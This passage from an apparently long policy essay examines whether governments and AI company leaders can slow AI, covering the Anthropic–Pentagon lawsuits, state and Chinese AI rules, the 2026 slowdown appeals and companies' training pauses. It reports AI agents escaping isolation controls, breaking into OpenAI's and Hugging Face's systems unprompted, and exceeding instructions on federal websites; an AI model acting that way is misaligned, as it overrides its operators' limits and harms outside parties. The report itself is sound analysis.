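Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) pointed out that the department was still using Anthropic's models, which was odd if it thought them dangerous. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but found that it had unlawfully punished the company for its opinions and given it no chance to respond first. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her as writing that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of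 the Administration's views".

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), this decision supports limits on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of military systems, but it could not lawfully use the first designation to punish Anthropic more widely.

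The government did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic lost its customer. The Washington Times also reported Lin's observation that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its restrictions on the military. Once an army has a model, the developer's control over its use depends on the contract and on courts that will enforce it.

The outcome also depended on there being several suppliers. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic without giving up frontier AI because OpenAI and others were willing to sell. If one developer had been far ahead, it could have held out for much better terms, and the government would have had a stronger reason to take control of it. Rivalry between companies thus strengthened the state, although competition can also weaken those in charge.

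### Legislators

American legislators can ban AI systems, but so far they have mostly required companies to disclose more about them. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. But some very capable models fall below the law's threshold, as Kaplan's figures for Claude showed.

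New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than Anthropic earned every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits. None of these laws limits how capable a model can be.

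In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought that, after amendments, the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the milder law a year later. Most of the industry got roughly what it wanted, although its leaders had disagreed about the bill.

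The industry did less well in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. This suggests that senators of both parties wanted to keep some control over AI, though not necessarily to stop its development, since many may simply have been defending their states' right to legislate.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to block superintelligent AI in September 2026 by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz considers that kind of AI to be Anthropic's core business plan. If he is right,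 even the narrower ban would threaten a leading company's plans.

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, but not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a campaign group, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wanted one permissive national policy to replace state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

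The Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI seemed to have decided few races outside some local contests. Candidates backed by the safety groups may therefore have won for other reasons. The industry's spending still did not get it a friendly Congress. Any strong bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

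### China's leadership

China's leaders can control companies more directly than American officials can. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, one of the world's most valuable financial companies, two days before trading was to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder and controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators the previous month.

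China's government says it wants AI throughout the economy. A State Council plan of August 2025 called for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government also wants to decide what AI tells people. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine state power. Services that might influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and 302 had registered by the end of 2024.

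Officials turned the rules into a test in a technical standard from that year. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. It also needs at least 500 sensitive but acceptable questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

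These rules allow the technology with conditions, much as the Ottoman government licensed printing but excluded religious books. They also leave room for development. The final version softened a draft requirement that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, and the rules don't cover systems that a company develops without offering them to the public.

China's government is also a major customer. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined whether China's rulers benefit from AI and whether Chinese AI companies benefit from serving them. They combined records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts, and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

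Places with a lot of unrest may differ from quiet places in many other ways, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects protest but does not depend on what a local government buys. People protest less in the rain, for example. Weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere. This suggests that the technology helped to suppress protest, though other measures that officials adopted at the same time could explain some of the effect.

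The companies also produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers, in the two years after winning a facial recognition contract, and became more likely to export. This is probably in part because government work gives them access to large amounts of data. In this case the ruling group had no reason to block AI, because it gained both security and a stronger industry.

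The study ends before chatbots arrived. Language models pose a different problem for a ruling party because, unlike surveillance cameras, chatbots also give citizens information. So far, the Chinese government has promoted both technologies and censored the chatbots.

### Professionals whose work AI threatens

Lawyers, accountants, programmers and other professionals are numerous and well connected, though most are not elites who control a society's decisions. About 70 million Americans work in management and professional jobs, more than two-fifths of the workforce. Roughly a third of members of Congress have law degrees. AI doesn't threaten all of these workers, and many benefit from it, but even a fraction of them could form a large political movement.

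Some professionals with a union or a licence have already restricted AI in their work. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI or credit it as a writer. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy, with support from the state's social workers. Mokyr expected skilled workers to turn to regulators because they can't compete with machines in the market. Each of these measures covers one occupation and affects the use of AI much more than its development.

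Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) considers a more violent possibility. In it, Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, relies on work by Peter Turchin and Jack Goldstone, who study why states collapse. They look for two conditions: falling or stagnant living standards for most people, and too many educated people competing for too few elite positions. They found that about three-quarters of past societies with both suffered some kind of political collapse, such as a revolution.

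Heath thinks the United States already meets both conditions, and that AI could make the second much worse by replacing educated workers. Unlike the factory workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines, these people would know how to organise and would have contacts in government and the army. They could become a "counter-elite" and lead a discontented public against the leaders who had backed AI.

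Blocking AI could plausibly become popular this way, but the three-quarters figure is a poor guide to how likely that is, because it comes from past societies, many of which gave people no peaceful way to remove their rulers. American professionals who lose their jobs can vote, donate and sue, and would probably try all of these before rebelling. Heath concentrates on the danger of upheaval rather than on whether a victorious counter-elite could stop AI.

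### How elites' opinions differ from the public's

Business leaders are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In a 2025 survey by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, 93% of corporate leaders expected AI to have a positive effect on society within five years, compared with 80% of investors and 58% of the public. Most of these leaders run companies that buy AI, so their optimism probably reflects what they expect it to do for their own businesses.

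People who work on AI are also more hopeful than the public. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and fewer worried that it would go too far.

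In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, so their answers may not predict how people would vote if the rules meant a weaker economy or a Chinese lead. Legislators have to make such choices, and their record lies between the executives' optimism and the public's caution. They have defended the states' power to regulate AI, but have used it for disclosure rules and audits rather than for limits on capability.

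### How long could one group hold AI back?

A company or government can restrict only the models it can reach, so its control is limited by how soon others can offer something similar. Open-weight models are the best measure of this, because nobody can withdraw them after release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months. Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

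If those gaps stay the same, anyone with suitable hardware will be able to run a model as good as today's best public ones sometime between March and July 2027. An American law that stopped the five leading companies tomorrow would not prevent this by itself. It could still delay later models, because nobody has trained them yet.

The gap could understate the leading companies' advantage. They have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead is larger than the gap between public models. Developers of open-weight models also learn from the leaders' published work and can train on their models' answers. If the leaders stopped, these developers might slow down and take much longer than three months to make the next advance on their own.

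The short gap also limits some elites much more than others. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which no American president or chief executive can command. China's leaders could tell those companies to stop publishing their models, as their treatment of Ant Group suggests. The American and Chinese governments together could cut off most of the supply of new open-weight models, though neither could recall models already published.

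### Do elites act as one group?

The people who control AI development clearly don't all want the same thing. The Pentagon tried to exclude a leading American AI company from its supply chain while another company took its place. Money from the AI industry funded opposing campaigns in the same election. The president told his lawyers to challenge state laws that legislators of both parties had refused to override.

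Many of these people still have strong common interests. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it, so it profits if Anthropic succeeds. A photograph published with Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei and Zuckerberg beside Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, seven months after Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Most of the disputes are about who sells AI, who may use it and on what terms, and few powerful people have argued that AI should not advance at all.

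Company owners and both governments mostly promote AI and try to shape it in their own favour. State legislators shape it more lightly. The few who want to block it, such as Sanders and Casar, do not control the presidency or a frontier developer, and professionals threatened by AI have won restrictions only within their own fields. In Russia under Nicholas I, by contrast, the ruler himself feared the technology.

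It also fits either theory, because most of these elites don't want to stop AI. Their power is easier to judge in cases where they have tried to use it against a company's wishes, and there the results are mixed. Anthropic lost its military business but kept its restrictions. China's chatbots comply with censorship, but their developers publish models for the whole world. Stopping frontier development would be much harder than either, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to want it.

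## What happened when AI company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026?

In September 2026, the leaders of four of the five frontier developers said publicly that AI should develop more slowly. Few people have more control over AI. Its development should have slowed afterwards if people like them set the pace, but the companies should have carried on much as before if competition does.

### The 2023 letter

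An earlier appeal had failed. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, but Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis did not.

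No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced xAI that July, and within a year of the letter Google and Anthropic had both released models that rivalled GPT-4.

But the letter was a poor test of what elites can do, because most of the people who could have carried out the pause didn't want one. Amodei still thinks they were right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have made good use of the time (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how dangerous AI behaves.

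### From a dropped promise to a public request

Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a more flexible policy. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

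The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by June Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and that the company said it would help build the systems a credible slowdown would need. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

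The "employees" who signed included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the signatories were asking the government for help with a problem that their own decisions were creating. The signatories said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, the chief scientist of a smaller developer, Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

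The danger became much less hypothetical that month because of an incident at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the AI agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July.

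### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay giving two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It had hurt nobody and done little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

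Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that somebody independent can check whether it is keeping its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check compliance.

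Anthropic committed to giving evaluators access whatever its rivals did, but it made no commitment to slow down. Amodei also wrote that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals backed him within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Berkowitz found this surprising, believing that Musk had never joined an industry-wide call for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At seven in the evening Hassabis called the essay's direction correct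 but said the details needed working through.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the only leader of a frontier developer who did not endorse the essay that day, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

Most of the objections concerned China, where Berkowitz saw nobody having a similar change of heart. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, spent the day arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. That night he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was only a bid for "regulatory capture" (getting rules written to suit the companies themselves) or an election-season trick.

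Amodei had partly anticipated the objection. He wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, would limit how much democracies could slow down by themselves, and that Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down by more than that lead.

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the two agreed to share information about AI dangers and to coordinate on safety. The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

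### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump brought the companies together at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

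The Accord overlaps with Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, but it covers how companies check their models, not how fast they build them. This may be why Zuckerberg, who had not endorsed the essay, was willing to sign. At the White House he spoke about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

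Amodei and Sacks both welcomed the Accord, for nearly opposite reasons. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", which fits the text's mention of future "laws or regulations". Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which seemed to imply that little more was needed.

The Accord got its first deadlines two months later. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are settled.

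### What did the companies delay?

OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some training during the summer, before any of the September announcements, and both did so again later.

| Company | What it held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Riskier practice tasks for unreleased models, and outside tests of their hacking skills | Its incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks for the practice tasks |
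| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Its agents' conduct on government websites | Until it had more safeguards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |

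Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes next, when the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Models have learned to act as agents through reinforcement learning, but they can also learn to cheat, so this stage was a natural one to pause.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the first time it paused any development for safety reasons. On 7 August, the company decided that an unreleased model called Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules. Those rules committed it to pausing development in that case, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI told the Trump administration that it would delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows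 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A promise made in advance therefore had some effect at OpenAI, a few months after Anthropic had dropped a similar one. OpenAI then added safeguards that included monitoring its models, which it estimated took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

The pause did not delay Astra for long. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI published *Path to Astra*. *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also set out the extra safeguards OpenAI planned for the model's release.

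Anthropic disclosed its summer pause the same day. It had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they had posted already public information from the securities regulator elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

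Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the best evidence that a company would slow down without an accident to force it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by its chief executive on 30 November, set out what he wanted from legislation and what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off its next model mainly to protect the trained parameters from theft and to get better at making the model behave as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

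Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run is substantial relative to a lead of a few months, but it may do little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. His estimate is low because Anthropic didn't stop its research, so its staff could keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when the run began.

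He thought more highly of another Anthropic measure, a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait applies to every such model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimated that, if the practice continued, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from modeling a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

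Amodei wanted the law to make every company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days to begin with. Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the waiting period it recommended for the whole industry. A company would behave roughly this way if it believed in the measure but worried that waiting the full period would put it at a disadvantage while its rivals didn't wait at all.

Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements had even less visible effect. Neither announced a delay at his own company when he backed the essay. But the use of outside evaluators did spread beyond Anthropic. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors.

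### Did AI advance more slowly?

Nothing published by early December showed a slowdown. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's reviews that month reported scores of 70% and 79%, respectively, on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people can solve without training. Frontier models had scored less than 1% on it in March.

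METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour on earlier tasks for the best model in March 2025.

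At that rate, six weeks of progress lengthens the tasks by about 30%. If the whole industry had made no progress for six weeks, the best models would have managed tasks of about 21 hours instead of 27. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement caused a delay of two or three days, which makes a difference of less than 2%, too small for any test to detect.

These figures are still weak evidence of whether the September appeals had an effect. A model released in November was probably well into training by September. Altman said in August that OpenAI's pause would affect later releases, not the next one, according to Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. METR's trend also includes models from well before the appeals. Any slowdown would first appear in 2027's models, and even then it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary run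 of bad luck in research.

### Why did the leaders ask for a slowdown?

The simplest explanation is that the leaders meant what they said, but each was afraid to slow down first. Their public statements and Anthropic's reversal in February both fit this explanation well. Their fears seem to have changed between February and September. In the race models described earlier, a developer's decision to race depends on how much harm it expects, and AI agents' attacks on real companies that summer gave everyone a reason to raise their estimate.

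OpenAI's summer pause also went against its short-term commercial interests. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Liu reported that some investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic.

But outsiders had no good way to check why OpenAI paused. Liu quoted online commenters who suspected marketing or thought safety might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Basu mentioned a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's AI agents first attacked outsiders. The report appeared during an OpenAI event launching new products for AI agents. Evaluators inside the companies could eventually settle such doubts, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step even if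 nobody ever slows down.

Sacks said the companies called for a slowdown because they wanted rules that favoured them. They did stand to gain, because an agreed slowdown would protect whoever was ahead at the time. Amodei himself presented a coordinated slowdown as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Large companies can also afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones.

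However, some of what Amodei asked for would hurt Anthropic's business. He wanted the government to be able to block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance with a new law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to escape regulation would normally want the opposite. Sacks had also proposed testing whether the companies would slow down before the government made them. Anthropic passed that test in November, though only by six weeks, and less than two weeks after it had sold shares to the public.

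Voters and accidents probably explain the timing better than either of these motives. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections. Data centres had become unpopular, and legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Bernie Sanders was already proposing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

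The pauses usually came soon after accidents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the summer's pauses. But when OpenAI announced its pause, it cited only the Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its internal research. The employees may still have made pausing easier, since a chief executive who stops a training run needs staff who agree.

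Public pressure can't explain everything. Anthropic asked for the option of a slowdown in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed its six-week delay after the election. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said before the essay that companies might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor. The leaders of at least these two companies seem to have been genuinely worried, and to have said so most loudly when it also helped them politically.

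### Why not stop altogether?

Amodei asked for a slower pace but called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring enormous benefits, especially in medicine, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He also defended his company's place near the front of the race. Anthropic tries to create what he calls a "race to the top", in which it adopts a safety practice and market forces push its rivals to copy it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He admits the method works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead also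 speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this a bad trade-off. By racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic gives others a reason to race too. The example would have to be very good to outweigh that, and he considered Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei conceded that a company can also set an example from second place, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic has to lead. Mowshowitz agreed with him about state laws and lawsuits, and about China. The United States has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chips, and in his view it has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

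Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, because he doubts researchers are close to knowing how to make a superintelligent system do what people intend.

The United States may not be able to pause alone for even the year or two that Amodei thinks would do the most good. The best public models are three months ahead of China's best open-weight model. The overall American lead may be longer, and export controls might extend it, but probably not to two years. So by Amodei's own reasoning, that pause depends on some agreement with China, which he treated as the last and hardest of his steps.

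Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and that they should then go as slowly as they can without losing.

This plan depends on China responding to a pause with restraint. If China used the pause to catch up, the United States would lose some of the lead that Lifland's fallback plan requires. Lifland accepts that risk because he thinks a slowdown in one country cannot make AI safe anyway. Amodei evidently disagrees. He wrote little about international agreement in his second essay, which Lifland took to mean that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

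### How did the two claims do?

The leaders who called for restraint mostly went on building, as the competition claim predicted. Two of the companies held back particular training runs for a few weeks at a time, usually after an accident, but released stronger models within months. Nearly all of the people involved cited rivals as a reason for continuing, which the claim also predicts.

The evidence gave less support to the stricter claim that a company that holds back alone loses ground to the rest. If that were true, OpenAI's pauses should have hurt it, and Anthropic should not have been willing to delay pretraining without a promise from anyone else. Yet in November OpenAI still had one of the strongest models in the world. Companies seem able to hold back for a while to work on safety, perhaps a few weeks or months, without being overtaken, but nobody tried to find out how long.

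If elites control AI, development should slow when those in charge want it to. In the autumn of 2026 the people in charge disagreed with each other, so the apparent failure of this prediction is not clear evidence against elite control. Four company leaders wanted a slower pace, but Zuckerberg did not join them, and the president, who had more power than any of them, openly opposed it. His opposition mattered because the companies needed the government's help to make a legal agreement among themselves, and only he could negotiate with China.

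A defender of the elite-control claim could therefore fairly say that the most powerful member of the elite wanted AI to go ahead under light supervision, and that he got it. But Trump's stated reason for refusing a slowdown was the US lead over China. Competition shaped what he wanted, as it did when Alexander II built railways after the Crimean War. If Trump had shared Amodei's fears and ordered the five companies to slow down, the result would have been much better evidence of whether anyone can slow AI down.

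## Would today's elites stay in control of much more powerful AI?

If a president today ordered AI companies to slow down, executives and engineers would have to carry out the order, and police officers and judges would have to enforce it if the companies refused. A president's power depends largely on other people's willingness to obey. If AI could do these people's jobs, a president would depend on them much less, but could come to depend on the AI.

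### Why rulers need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Most governments also need citizens who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. All of these people can refuse. The janissaries helped depose Selim III rather than accept his reforms. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

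Employees are a similar check on a company's leaders. OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out in 2023 because most of the staff threatened to leave with him. If AI systems had been doing the staff's work, the board could probably have ignored the threat.

Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. AI could weaken that need. States could tax AI companies instead of workers, and use surveillance systems and autonomous weapons for much of the work of police and soldiers. Software could also draft and interpret laws that officials now apply with some discretion.

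### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues, is about how many people a leader has to please and what it takes to please them. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) define the selectorate as everyone who has a real say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, for example, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee.

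The University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) contain a simple version of the model. A ruler has revenue R and needs W supporters from a selectorate of S people. A challenger can promise to split all the revenue among his own coalition of W people, giving each R/W. But a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of joining that coalition, so the promise is worth (W/S) × (R/W), or R/S. The ruler can therefore retain each supporter by paying just over R/S. This costs him about (W/S) × R in total, and he keeps the rest.

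The table shows what this means for a ruler with revenue of 100,000.

| Situation | Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Payment to each | Total cost | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers and officials | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| AI replaces most of them | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| The selectorate shrinks equally | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
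| Only 200 engineers can run the AI | 100 | 200 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A ruler who replaces nine-tenths of his supporters with AI saves a great deal if he can easily find substitutes for those who remain, but nothing if the selectorate (the people he can draw supporters from) shrinks in the same proportion. If he comes to depend on 100 engineers and only 200 people could do their work, he is much worse off than he was with a human army.

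Citizens outside a ruler's coalition tend to lose as the coalition shrinks. Suppose a network of clinics costs 500 and is worth 1 to each of the country's 100,000 people. A ruler with 1,000 supporters builds the clinics, because giving each supporter a gift of the same value would cost 1,000. A ruler with 100 supporters can give each of them that gift for a total of 100, so he doesn't build the clinics, even though they would be worth 200 times their cost to the country.

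The source of the revenue matters too. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that public goods such as a free press make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue, but also help them organise a rebellion. Censorship therefore costs a ruler money if he relies on taxes, but not if he relies on oil or foreign aid. They found that governments with such unearned revenue tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while those without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. Revenue from data centres that employ few people would be more like oil revenue than income tax.

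In the simple model, supporters have only what the ruler pays them. Real generals and business owners often have power of their own, so keeping them may cost a ruler a lot, and dropping them may be dangerous. AI also would not automatically shrink every coalition. If elections continued and officials respected the results, an American president would need as many votes as before, no matter how few Americans had jobs.

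### Could a small group seize power with AI?

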